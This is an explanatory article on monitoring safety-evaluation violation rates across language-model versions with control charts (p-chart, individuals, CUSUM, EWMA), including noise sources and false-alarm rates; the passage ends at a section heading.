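# Monitoring safety evaluation scores across model versions: control charts, run rules and false alarms under non-normal noise

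## What is being monitored, and what counts as a false alarm?

Companies that build large language models test each new model for safety before they release it, and they repeat many of the same tests on the next one, so the results form a series. When a score gets worse, someone has to decide whether the model has become less safe or whether the score changed by chance, as it might if the old model were tested again. Factories have faced the same decision for a century. In 1924 Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Labs, proposed the control chart, a plot of repeated measurements in time order with limits above and below their usual level. Engineers would look for a cause when a point fell outside the limits.

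In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), the statistician Yao Xie treats trustworthy deployment as a process control problem, where the question is whether a system's behaviour has changed. Xie mostly considers deployed systems, where users write the prompts and the mix of prompts changes over time. Testing successive versions is simpler because the developer can keep the prompts fixed and change only the model.

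### One number per checkpoint

Monitoring starts with a fixed set of harmful prompts that a safe model should decline or redirect. A developer runs every prompt on a checkpoint, which is a saved state of a model during or after training. A judge, which is a second model or a classifier, labels each answer safe or unsafe. The violation rate is the share of prompts that get an unsafe answer. The monitored series is the violation rate of each checkpoint, plotted in order. A checkpoint that the developer releases or considers releasing is called a version.

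Suppose the set has 400 prompts and the violation rate has held steady at 2%, so an average run produces 8 violations. If each answer independently has a 2% chance of being unsafe, only 14% of runs will have exactly 8 violations, and 79% will have 5 to 11. Real scores have other sources of noise (for instance, a judge can label the same answer differently on two occasions), but assuming independence is enough to define the terms.

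The next checkpoint produces 14 violations, a rate of 3.5%. On the same assumption, an unchanged model gives 14 or more in 3.3% of runs, about one run in 31. Calling this result significant at the 0.05 level would be defensible if it were a single comparison planned in advance, but the developer also made a comparison at the last checkpoint and will make another at the next.

### In control, regression, false alarm

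A process is in control when its scores vary only by the noise already present in the baseline, which is the set of earlier scores the developer uses to estimate the expected level and spread. Scores can be in control and still be unacceptable. For example, a model that gives unsafe answers to 2% of harmful prompts month after month is in control, even if 2% is far too many.

A regression is a real rise in the underlying violation rate from one version to a later one. The underlying rate is the value the measured rate would converge to if the evaluation were rerun indefinitely, and it can't be observed directly. A false alarm is an alarm raised while the process is in control, and a missed regression is a regression that raises no alarm.

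Under those definitions, an alarm can be true even if the model has not regressed. For example, if the developer switches to a stricter judge and the count jumps to 20, the alarm is true because the judge changed. An alarm on this kind of chart is evidence of a change somewhere in the prompts, model or judge, and it takes further work to trace that change to the model.

Both errors do harm. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes a passage from OpenAI's system card for its GPT-6.2 models, in which the company reports that it adjusted the models' refusal boundaries after seeing regressions in jailbreak resistance. If the regressions were real, this is the response we would want. If they were noise, the same adjustment could make the models refuse more legitimate requests with no benefit. Bell's engineers had already learned that constantly correcting for ordinary scatter makes a process more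 variable.

### Why charts count the checkpoints until an alarm

The run length is the number of scores plotted up to and including the first alarm. Xie writes it as an alarm time, the first moment *t* at which a statistic computed from the scores so far exceeds a threshold *b*. In the simplest chart, the statistic is the latest count, so a threshold of 13 triggers an alarm at a count of 14 or more.

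The average run length, or ARL, is the mean of this number over many repetitions of the whole series. While the process is in control, longer is better. If each score is independent and has the same probability *a* of raising a false alarm, the ARL follows in one step. The first score always counts as one. With probability 1 − *a* it raises no alarm, and the wait starts afresh with the same mean as before. So ARL = 1 + (1 − *a*) × ARL, which gives

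ARL = 1/*a*.

An alarm at 14 violations has *a* = 0.0327 and therefore an in-control ARL of about 31 checkpoints.

A 5% significance test would also raise the alarm at 14 violations, since 13 or more has a probability of 6.2% and 14 or more is the first count with a probability below 5%. If a developer applies that test at 20 successive checkpoints of a model whose violation rate never changes, the chance of at least one "significant" rise is 49%. Each p-value is correct, but only for its own comparison, whereas the ARL measures how often the routine as a whole will give a false alarm.

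It measures speed of detection on the same scale, too. Suppose the underlying rate doubles to 4%. The calculated figures for the 400-prompt benchmark are:

| Alarm at | False-alarm probability per checkpoint | In-control ARL | Chance of catching the doubling at the first checkpoint | Mean checkpoints to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or more | 11% | 9 | 88% | 1.1 |
| 14 or more | 3.3% | 31 | 73% | 1.4 |
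| 17 or more | 0.34% | 297 | 43% | 2.3 |
| 20 or more | 0.02% | about 4,700 | 18% | 5.5 |

The right row depends on the application. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, report that most research evaluates charts at an in-control ARL of 200 or 370, but they recommend choosing the figure based on the application and the relative consequences of false and missed alarms. In their example, a project on mosquito counts related to dengue, the analysts wanted ten years between false signals, so they used an ARL of 10 for yearly data and 120 for monthly data. A developer who tests a checkpoint every week and can accept one false alarm a year needs an ARL of about 52. Setting the alarm at 15 violations gives an ARL of 62. Under that policy, 14 violations is a high score but does not trigger an alarm, and the developer would have decided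 this before seeing the score.

Run lengths vary widely. Most are shorter than the mean and a few are much longer, so at the 14-violation threshold, half of all first false alarms occur by checkpoint 21, although the mean is 31. Even with an ARL of 370, there is a 13% chance of a false alarm in the first 50 checkpoints.

The share of alarms that are false depends on how often real regressions happen, and it can be much higher than the false-alarm probability of 3.3%. If one checkpoint in ten has double the usual rate, about 29% of alarms at 14 or more are false, and if only one in fifty does, the share rises to 69%. A team whose training rarely damages safety will therefore find that most of its alarms are false, even though the chart is working as designed.

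Zwetsloot and colleagues point out that ARL is most useful when the process stops at a signal. A release gate is close to that, since the version waits while somebody investigates. At checkpoints in the middle of a training run, training may well continue after a signal, so one would also want to know what share of real changes the chart detects and how long it takes to detect them. The ARL formula 1/*a* assumes that the baseline rate is known, but five baseline runs of 400 prompts give only an estimate of 2%, with a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. Any error in that estimate affects every later comparison.

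### Ordinary variation, findable causes and the two phases

Shewhart's chart distinguishes two sources of variation. Common causes are the many small influences always present in a process, which move every score a little. Assignable causes are specific events that someone could identify and, if necessary, remove. For a safety benchmark, the randomness in a model's word choice is a common cause. A batch of fine-tuning data that taught the model to go along with role-play requests would be an assignable cause.

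People who look for the reason an evaluation found 9 violations rather than 8 will always find a plausible explanation, because something in the nine transcripts will look new. The chart's limits are meant to restrict how often people do such searches. A score outside the limits doesn't prove that a cause exists, and there may still be one when the score is inside them.

Charting has two phases because the developer first has to measure ordinary variation. In Phase I the developer collects a set of scores in time order, then checks in retrospect whether they were stable, whether any stands out, and what level and spread describe the rest. Points with an identified and removable cause should be taken out of the baseline, but merely inconvenient ones should stay because, as Zwetsloot and colleagues warn, removing valid data biases the estimates. Suppose ten baseline runs gave 80 violations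 in total, 14 of them in one run. Dropping that run because it looks high lowers the average from 8 to 7.3, which makes every later checkpoint look worse by comparison.

Average run length (ARL) does not apply in this phase because the data set is fixed, so there is no wait for an alarm to measure. The usual measure is the probability of at least one false alarm in the set. For ten stable runs and an alarm threshold of 14, it is 28%.

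In Phase II the developer freezes the baseline and compares each new score with it. Zwetsloot and colleagues add a Phase 0 before Phase I, for deciding what to measure and checking that the measurement works, and a Phase III after Phase II, for revising limits that no longer fit. On a safety benchmark, Phase 0 means choosing the prompts and testing the judge. Mistakes in this phase are hard to repair later because changing the prompts or the judge makes the old baseline useless.

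Model developers do not always keep a fixed baseline. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reinforcement learning workflow in which teams audit checkpoints for behavioural regressions, accept or reject each version, and use the accepted ones as references for later comparisons. Updating the reference with each release can hide a slow decline, because each version is only slightly worse than the one before.

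### What a developer publishes

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which was released in July 2026, provides a public example of a comparison between versions. It reports a harmless response rate, the share of harmful prompts whose answers did not facilitate the harm, over 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, Opus 5 scored 96.34% (± 0.16%) and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, scored 97.46% (± 0.13%). The violation rate therefore rose from 2.54% to 3.66%, a relative increase of 44%. Anthropic calls the newer score "slightly below" that of recent models.

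The comparison reports uncertainty, but neither the table nor its caption explains what the ± means. It could be one standard error or half the width of a 95% interval, which is about two standard errors. The distinction hardly matters for the headline figure. If the two scores are treated as independent, the gap of 1.12 points is more than five standard errors on the first reading and more than ten on the second, so sampling noise of the reported size cannot explain it. "Slightly" can only describe the size of the drop. Anthropic attributes the drop mainly to answers on illegal substances and disordered eating that gave more operational detail than was warranted, which is the sort of finding an engineer would hope for after an alarm.

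On the consumer site claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, the same two models scored 98.54% (± 0.14%) and 98.79% (± 0.09%). The drop is 1.5 standard errors if the ± is a standard error, which would be unremarkable, and 2.9 if it is a 95% half-width, which would be hard to dismiss. The table doesn't show which applies.

The size of a drop alone is a poor guide to how strong the evidence for it is. In multi-turn child-safety conversations without a system prompt, Opus 4.8 behaved appropriately in 89% (± 3%) and Opus 5 in 86% (± 4%). This three-point drop is larger than the drop of 1.12 points, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

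Opus 5.5 came out two months later. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the model's single-turn harmless response rate as slightly lower than Opus 5's, again mainly because of illegal substances. This is the second small decline in a row in the Opus line. An outsider cannot safely plot all three models on one chart from the published numbers, because a series copied from successive cards would mix changes in the model with changes in the test. Anthropic notes in the Opus 5 card that older models' results differ from those in earlier cards because of "routine evaluation updates".

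OpenAI similarly advises against comparing scores directly with those from earlier system cards in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), because policies, graders and datasets evolve. The card gives 95% confidence intervals for results on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. But for the image tests, OpenAI writes that a regression on hateful content "is not statistically significant" without naming the statistical test.

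System cards also report many scores at once, and each one can raise a false alarm. A developer might keep a separate chart for each of 16 policy areas, each with 400 prompts, a 2% violation rate and an alarm at 17 violations. If the areas vary independently, the chance of at least one false alarm per version would be 5.2%, and the ARL would fall from 297 for a single chart to 19 for the set.

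## How much does a safety score move when the model has not changed?

Before calling a higher violation rate a regression, a developer has to know how much the rate varies when the model has not changed. The standard formula estimates this variation from only the rate and the number of prompts. Reusing the same prompts makes the rate vary less than the formula predicts, and anything that shifts many answers in the same direction at once makes it vary more.

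### The binomial standard error

Score each unsafe answer as 1 and each safe answer as 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being unsafe, its score has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Variances of independent quantities add up, so the number of violations in *n* answers has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the count by *n* turns it into a rate, whose standard deviation is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For 400 prompts and a violation rate of 2%, the binomial standard error is 0.70 percentage points, or 2.8 violations. Halving it takes four times as many prompts.

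The formula assumes that prompts are independent, newly drawn for each run, and equally likely to produce a violation. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, treat benchmark examples as independent draws from a single distribution, though they acknowledge that people may have picked the examples by hand. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, similarly treats the questions as a random sample from an infinite, unseen "super-population".

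The binomial formula for the standard deviation can still hold when some prompts produce unsafe answers more often than others. Suppose 5% of all possible prompts fail 40% of the time and the rest never fail. A randomly drawn prompt then has a 2% chance of a violation, and the count over 400 new prompts has a standard deviation of 2.8, the same as if every prompt failed 2% of the time. The formula gives the wrong standard deviation when the developer reuses the same 400 prompts.

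### The same prompts every time

Developers have a good reason to reuse prompts, since otherwise a worse score could simply mean a harder set. With fixed prompts, let *p*ᵢ be the probability that prompt *i* gets an unsafe verdict in any one run. If the verdicts are independent, the variance of the violation rate across reruns is Σ*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*n*². This is never larger than the binomial value for the same average *p*, because

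Σ*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) = *np*(1 − *p*) − Σ(*p*ᵢ − *p*)²,

and a sum of squares can't be negative.

Suppose the fixed set has 380 prompts that never fail and 20 that each fail 40% of the time. The average is still 8 violations. The 380 prompts add nothing to the variance, and the other 20 add 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 each, for a total of 4.8. The standard deviation is 2.19 violations (0.55 points) instead of 2.8. If 8 prompts always failed and 392 never did, every run would have exactly 8 violations.

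Real prompts differ in how consistently a model answers them. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, and had a judge label every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of prompts got the same label all 20 times. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, labels varied most where the line between acceptable and harmful is vague. For 89% of copyright-related requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed, but none of the 15 self-harm prompts fell below that threshold.

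A developer who wants to know whether the model behaves worse on these 400 prompts can ignore how they were chosen and should use 2.19. To estimate how often the model fails on all prompts of this kind, the developer should use 2.8, because another 400 from the same source might include 16 vulnerable prompts, or 24. Miller splits the total variance in the same way, into variation between questions and random variation in the answers to each one. In the example, the choice of prompts accounts for 39% of the variance and the answers for 61%.

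A chart on a fixed benchmark tracks only how the model performs on those 400 prompts. It can detect a decline on them with fairly little noise, but it can't detect a weakness to a jailbreak style that none of them uses.

Running each prompt several times reduces only the noise in the answers. With four answers per prompt, the rerun standard deviation halves, from 0.55 points to 0.27. The standard error for all such prompts falls only from 0.70 to 0.51, and cannot fall below 0.44 with any number of repeats. Miller warns against pooling answers as if each came from a separate prompt, because several answers to one question are not independent draws. Pooling the 1,600 answers here would give 0.35, which is too high for the rerun standard deviation and too low for the standard error.

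### Prompts built from templates

A developer might write 40 jailbreak stories and insert ten different harmful requests into each. A model that falls for a story once is more likely to fall for it again, so the ten answers are correlated. Suppose each template supplies *m* prompts, and any two answers from the same template have correlation *r*. The variance of their sum then contains *m* individual variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, each *r* times as large as a variance. Compared with independent prompts, the variance grows by the factor

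1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

which survey statisticians call the design effect. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 1.9. The standard error rises from 0.70 to 0.96 points, and the 400 prompts carry about as much information as 210 independent ones.

To correct for this in language-model evaluations, Miller uses the clustered standard error, a technique from the social sciences. It estimates the correlation from the data by summing the products of deviations for every pair of questions in the same group. On results from Anthropic models, the clustered standard error was 1.10 times the ordinary one for RACE-H, a reading test; 1.88 times for MGSM, which repeats the same maths problems in several languages; and 3.05 times for DROP, another reading test with many questions per passage. MGSM has 2,500 questions in 250 groups of ten, so its ratio implies a correlation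 of about 0.28. If a developer translated every harmful prompt into seven languages and the answers were correlated to the same degree, the standard error would be about 1.6 times the binomial one.

Rerunning one checkpoint on fixed prompts won't reveal this correlation, since only the random part of each answer varies. The correlation matters once the weights change. A little more training might make a model slightly more receptive to one story, which would shift the scores on all ten prompts that use it. Scores from neighbouring checkpoints can then vary more than scores from reruns of either one.

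### Randomness in the answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from candidates with different probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often it picks a less likely candidate. At temperature zero, known as greedy decoding, it always takes the most likely one. In Larsen's tests, the label changed at least once in five runs for 12.6% to 23.6% of prompts at temperature 1.0, depending on the model, and for 4.9% to 12.0% at temperature zero.

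Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise unless the developer wants to study the model at the lower setting. Suppose greedy decoding gave every prompt its more likely outcome. The 20 prompts that fail 40% of the time would never fail, and the benchmark score would be 0% in every run, but users at the ordinary temperature would still get unsafe answers to 40% of those requests.

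Greedy decoding doesn't make runs identical, either, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the sum. BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, has steps of about 0.008 just above 1. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives 1.0078, but starting from 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time gives exactly 1, because each addition rounds back down. The order in which a graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers depends on the hardware and on how many prompts it handles together. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice.

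*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of rounding on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one reasoning model, accuracy on the competition maths test AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 points, which is the source of the often-repeated "up to 9%". But AIME'24 has just 30 problems, so a single answer is worth 3.3 points, and the binomial standard error can reach 9.1 points. Rounding alone therefore varied the score about as much as if the model had a 50% chance of getting each problem right. On a 500-problem maths test, the standard deviations for the four models were between 0.8 and 1.6 points.

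The two models that didn't reason at length varied by less than 2 points, even on AIME'24. Scores on safety tests with short refusals probably vary by similarly small amounts, but they may vary more if the model reasons at length before refusing.

Yuan and colleagues reduced the standard deviation on the 500-problem test to 0.23 points or less by using 32-bit arithmetic, which doubles memory use and running time. Software can instead fix the order of addition whatever the batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that this slows matrix multiplication by roughly 20% and doesn't give matching results across different kinds of GPU. A developer who changes hardware between versions should therefore rerun the old version on the new hardware. Kübler and colleagues note that even speed-ups that are lossless in theory can change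 a model's answers at temperature zero.

Many changed answers can produce a small change in the score. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes greedy reruns on fixed prompts in which only 12% to 58% of responses were identical and 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts flipped. The flips nearly cancelled, so the aggregate gap moved by only 0.01 to 0.06. In the earlier example, 9.6 verdicts on the 20 vulnerable prompts would flip on average between two runs, or 2.4% of the 400, which is within the paper's range for flipped verdicts.

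A developer can get a rough estimate of rerun noise by running an old checkpoint once more and seeing how many items flip. The expected number of flips between two runs is 2Σ*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), so half the number of flips estimates the variance of the count.

### The judge and the test harness

Judges can also give different verdicts on identical text. Larsen found that when a model produced exactly the same answer twice, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave the two copies different verdicts in 0.44% of pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of pairs from Qwen 2.5 7B. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models 50 times which of two answers was better, and on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. That task is harder than spotting a safety violation because Yagubyan deliberately paired answers of similar quality. Setting the judge's temperature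 to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it.

Judges were steadier in other tests. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle text and images, reports very small standard deviations for most models across three rounds of scoring the same outputs. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, a judge scored 200 items per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. These intervals were narrow compared with the spread across all models, but about as wide as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking, and two successive versions of a model are likely to be about that close.

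Random mistakes by the judge do not make the binomial standard error too small, because *p*ᵢ, the probability of an unsafe verdict, already includes them. But they raise the measured rate. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, the expected count rises from 8 to about 12, and the binomial standard error rises from 0.70 to 0.85 points.

A change in the judge's standard is more serious because it moves the whole score. Larsen had two judges label the same 35,005 answers. Llama 3.1 70B counted 5.6% as full compliance and Claude 3.5 Haiku counted 8.3%, so switching from Llama to Claude would have looked like a 2.7-point regression. Yet the judges gave the same label 89% of the time. High agreement means little when one label is very common. If 2% of answers are violations, a judge that called every answer safe would agree with a perfect judge 98% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently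 Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found this problem in several safety judges.

Editing a judge model's instructions can change its verdicts, even if the judge model stays the same. When Yagubyan reworded the judging prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested.

The test harness is the software that sends the prompts, collects the answers and records the verdicts. Its most visible failure, a verdict the software can't read, seems rare and affected less than 0.1% of Larsen's cases. Silent failures are harder to count. If a server fault returns 40 empty answers and the harness records them as safe, the expected count of violations drops from 8 to 7.2, and the model looks slightly safer than it is. A harness that fails to load the system prompt could distort the score much more. Anthropic's published results for Claude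 Opus 5 imply a violation rate of 3.66% without a system prompt and 1.46% with the one used on claude.ai.

### When a whole run shifts

Independent randomness in the model or the judge cannot push the spread above the binomial value. Statisticians call variation beyond that value overdispersion. On a benchmark, it needs a cause that moves many verdicts together, such as a judge that is slightly stricter one week or a fault that affects a whole batch of answers.

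Suppose such causes shift the violation rate by a random amount in each run, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A judge whose rate of wrongly flagging safe answers varied by that much would be enough. Independent variances add, so the total standard deviation is

√(0.70² + 0.50²) = 0.86 points,

or 3.4 violations instead of 2.8. This assumes fresh prompts. With the fixed set of 20 vulnerable prompts, the total is √(0.55² + 0.50²) = 0.74 points, so a developer who used the binomial formula would be nearly right, because reusing the prompts and the shared shift happen to offset each other. No one should count on that, since either could be larger.

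Adding prompts does not remove a shift shared by all of them. With 10,000 prompts, the binomial standard error falls to 0.14 points, but the total standard error falls only to 0.52. A large benchmark can therefore have narrow published error bars and still move by several times their width when someone reruns it a month later. Control limits based on those error bars would raise far too many false alarms.

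Measuring how much the score moves requires repeating the whole evaluation, preferably on different days and with everything restarted, and comparing the observed variance with the variance the formula predicts. A handful of repeats can miss a moderate shift. For example, a shared shift of 0.5 points raises the variance by about half, but ten runs with no shift would show that much extra variance about one time in seven.

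### Noise between neighbouring checkpoints

Even if an evaluation is perfectly repeatable, the score can still move because the chart compares different checkpoints. A few more training steps change the weights slightly, which can tip borderline answers either way without making the model meaningfully safer or less safe. Rerunning a single checkpoint doesn't measure this variation.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research organisation, has measured it for its OLMo 2 models. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, took the final 30 checkpoints of each training run, spaced 1,000 steps apart, and scored them on 30 benchmarks. They defined noise as the standard deviation of the 30 scores divided by their mean. In a shorter account for the institute's website, Ai2's *Signal and Noise*, they point out that earlier work had mostly studied the error from a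 limited number of questions, which is a separate matter. A selection of their results, as percentages of the mean score:

| Benchmark | 1B model | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 15.3% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
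| HumanEval (programming) | 12.4% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 3.7% |

On ARC Challenge, the best and worst of the 1B model's last 30 checkpoints differed by 1.7 points of accuracy. A developer who tested only two of them could easily have mistaken the difference for progress or decline.

Tests with more questions were not reliably less noisy. AutoBencher, a machine-written test with over 30,000 questions, was noisier from checkpoint to checkpoint than a 300-question sample of ARC Easy. This would be expected if training steps shift scores on related questions together.

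The researchers also trained 20 extra 1B models, ten with different random starting weights and ten with the training data in a different order. Benchmarks that were noisy across late checkpoints were also noisy across these separate runs (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). A developer can therefore score existing checkpoints to estimate which benchmark scores would change if it trained the model again, without having to train more models.

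Five checkpoints are too few for a good estimate of this noise. When Heineman and colleagues picked five of the 30 at random, the standard deviation came within 20% of the value for all 30 at most 55% of the time. Twenty were enough for most benchmarks, but this check overstates the accuracy of the smaller sample because it is drawn from the same 30 scores it is compared with. For new, independent scores with normal noise, the calculated chance of being within 20% of the true standard deviation is 42% with five checkpoints and 78% with 20.

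The percentages don't carry over directly to safety scores. All 30 benchmarks test knowledge, maths or programming, and the measure counts any steady improvement over the last 30,000 steps as noise. Dividing by the mean is also awkward when failures are rare, because a movement of 0.5 points is 25% of a 2% violation rate but only 0.5% of the 98% safe-response rate for the same answers. The standard deviation in points or violations is easier to interpret on a safety chart.

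Late checkpoints of one training run are also more alike than two released versions, which may differ in data, training method and size. A developer can still easily copy the Ai2 method by scoring the last 20 or 30 checkpoints of a run on the safety benchmark and using their spread as a minimum estimate of the noise between versions.

How the developer collects the baseline determines which of these sources of variation it includes. Ten reruns of one checkpoint on the same afternoon capture the randomness in answers and verdicts, but not the variation between checkpoints or the judge's drift over weeks. If the chart will compare checkpoints scored a month apart, the baseline should consist of different checkpoints scored on different dates. Otherwise the limits will be too narrow, and people will investigate movements that any small training step could have produced.

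## How does a control chart set its alarm threshold?

A control chart's upper limit is the expected score plus a fixed number of standard deviations, conventionally three. The standard deviation measures the ordinary spread of scores. A developer can calculate it from a formula or estimate it from earlier scores, and the two methods can give different thresholds for the same benchmark.

### The p-chart

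The p-chart, where p stands for proportion, gets its spread from the binomial formula. On the 400-prompt benchmark, where the expected count is 8 and the binomial standard deviation is 2.8, the upper control limit is

8 + 3 × 2.8 = 16.4 violations,

so a count of 17 raises an alarm. The lower limit would be −0.4, which no count can reach, so at this violation rate the chart can only signal a rise.

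The method needs little data because it estimates only the average rate from the baseline and calculates the spread from that rate. But if the formula gets the spread wrong, the limit will be wrong too. For the fixed set with 20 vulnerable prompts, the standard deviation between reruns was 2.19 violations. A limit of 16.4 is 3.8 true standard deviations above the mean, so with normal noise an unchanged model would exceed it about once in 16,000 runs. The developer would rarely see a false alarm but would miss regressions that a tighter limit would catch. If shared shifts instead raise the standard deviation to 3.4, the same limit is only 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, and a false alarm occurs about once in 140 runs.

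### The individuals chart

The individuals chart estimates spread from the scores themselves. Suppose the last eight checkpoints gave 7, 11, 8, 4, 9, 13, 7 and 5 violations, which average 8. The absolute differences between neighbouring scores are 4, 3, 4, 5, 4, 6 and 2. Engineers call these differences moving ranges, and their average is 4.

If scores are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of √2 × σ and an average size of 2σ/√π, or 1.128σ. Minitab's *methods and formulas for moving range chart* lists this constant as d₂. Dividing the average moving range by 1.128 therefore gives an estimate of σ, here 4/1.128 = 3.55. The upper limit is

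8 + 3 × 3.55 = 18.6 violations,

so the alarm comes at 19.

The ordinary standard deviation of the eight scores would be simpler, but any change of level during the baseline would inflate it. If the expected count had stepped from 5 to 11 halfway through, the step would add 9 to a variance of about 8 and more than double it. Only one of the seven moving ranges would include the step. However, moving ranges make the limits too narrow when neighbouring scores resemble each other more than distant ones, as they might for checkpoints from a single training run, because the differences between neighbours are then small.

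The quality engineer Donald Wheeler advised using the individuals chart for proportions and counts too. Zwetsloot and colleagues agree that this works well if the variation between scores reflects only common causes and sampling error. The condition matters because the limits are calculated from all the variation in the baseline, whatever its cause. If the judge changed twice in that period, the limits will be too wide to flag similar changes later.

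The p-chart is the better choice if repeated runs have shown roughly binomial noise, or if there are too few scores to measure the noise. The individuals chart is better if there is a long baseline that includes the sources of variation likely to affect later comparisons. A developer can easily compute both estimates of σ, and with many scores a large gap between them is evidence against the binomial formula. With eight scores, the gap between 2.8 and 3.55 is weak evidence, because the standard error of the moving-range estimate is about a third of σ. The ordinary standard deviation of the same eight scores is 2.98, which would put the alarm back at 17.

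### Why three standard deviations?

If scores are normal and the developer knows their true mean and standard deviation, a score has a 0.135% chance of landing more than three standard deviations above the mean and the same chance of landing that far below it. A chart with both limits therefore has a false-alarm probability *a* of 0.27% per score, and its average run length (ARL) is 1/*a* = 1/0.0027 = 370 scores. If only worsening counts, the ARL is 1/0.00135 = 741. Published comparisons mostly use the two-sided figure, so someone who only wants to detect regressions can expect about half the published false-alarm rate.

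Zwetsloot and colleagues trace the three-sigma limit to Shewhart's 1931 book, which relied on Chebyshev's inequality. Under that inequality, at most one value in nine from any distribution lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. Shewhart gave the figure for a normal distribution, rounded to 0.003, in 1939. In *What are Control Charts?*, a page of its engineering handbook, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls a risk of two in a thousand "a purely arbitrary number" and adds that British statisticians generally prefer to fix the probability and derive the limit from it.

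The British approach suits a developer who already knows how much disruption false alarms cause. One false alarm in 52 checkpoints corresponds to an upper-tail probability of 1.9%, which on a normal curve puts the threshold 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, at 13.8 violations. This is approximate because binomial counts have a longer upper tail than the normal curve. The exact ARL is 31 for an alarm at 14 violations and 297 for an alarm at 17, compared with 52 and 741 under the normal curve.

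### Charts with memory

Both of these charts test each score separately, so six somewhat high scores in a row raise no alarm, even though together they may be strong evidence of a regression. Two other charts accumulate evidence from successive scores: the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, and the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart, which followed in 1959.

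A CUSUM keeps a running total of how far the scores exceed a reference value. Writing *x*ᵢ for the latest score and μ for the baseline mean, the total is

*C*ᵢ = max(0, *C*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ − μ − *k*σ),

starting from zero, and the alarm comes when it exceeds *h*σ. A chart for improvements would use a second total with the signs reversed. The usual choice for *k* is half the shift, in standard deviations, that the developer wants to detect quickly. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* uses *k* = ½ and *h* = 5. On the 400-prompt benchmark, each checkpoint then adds its count minus 9.4, and the alarm comes above 14. The total can't go below zero, so a long series of good scores does not build up credit that would hide a later regression.

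An EWMA is a weighted average of all scores so far,

*z*ᵢ = λ*x*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*z*ᵢ₋₁,

starting from *z*₀ = μ. With λ = 0.2, the latest score has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, the next 12.8%, and so on. The variance of a weighted average of independent scores is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which gives an upper limit of

μ + *L*σ√(λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)²ⁱ]),

where the final exponent is twice the checkpoint number. The term in square brackets approaches 1 as scores accumulate. For λ = 0.2 the square root then approaches one third, so the average varies only a third as much as single scores do. The chapter sets *L* = 2.938, which gives the same in-control ARL as its CUSUM. On the benchmark, the limit settles at 8 + 2.938 × 2.8/3 = 10.7 violations.

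Suppose the violation rate rises from 2% to 3% after the third checkpoint, so that the expected count goes from 8 to 12. A possible series of ten scores is:

| Checkpoint | Violations | CUSUM (limit 14) | EWMA | EWMA limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 8.20 | 9.65 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 7.76 | 10.11 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 7.81 | 10.36 |
| 4 | 12 | 2.6 | 8.65 | 10.50 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.2 | 8.92 | 10.59 |
| 6 | 13 | 6.8 | 9.73 | 10.65 |
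| 7 | 11 | 8.4 | 9.99 | 10.68 |
| 8 | 14 | 13.0 | 10.79 (alarm) | 10.70 |
| 9 | 13 | 16.6 (alarm) | 11.23 | 10.72 |
| 10 | 12 | 19.2 | 11.39 | 10.73 |

No count comes close to 17, so the p-chart raises no alarm. The EWMA crosses its limit at checkpoint 8 and the CUSUM at checkpoint 9, though a single series can't show which method is faster in general.

The CUSUM also helps estimate when the rise began and the new level of violations. It was last at zero at checkpoint 3, so the rise probably began at checkpoint 4. Dividing the CUSUM's total at the alarm by the six checkpoints after checkpoint 3, then adding the reference value, gives an estimated new level of 9.4 + 16.6/6 = 12.2 violations.

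### How quickly each chart detects a rise

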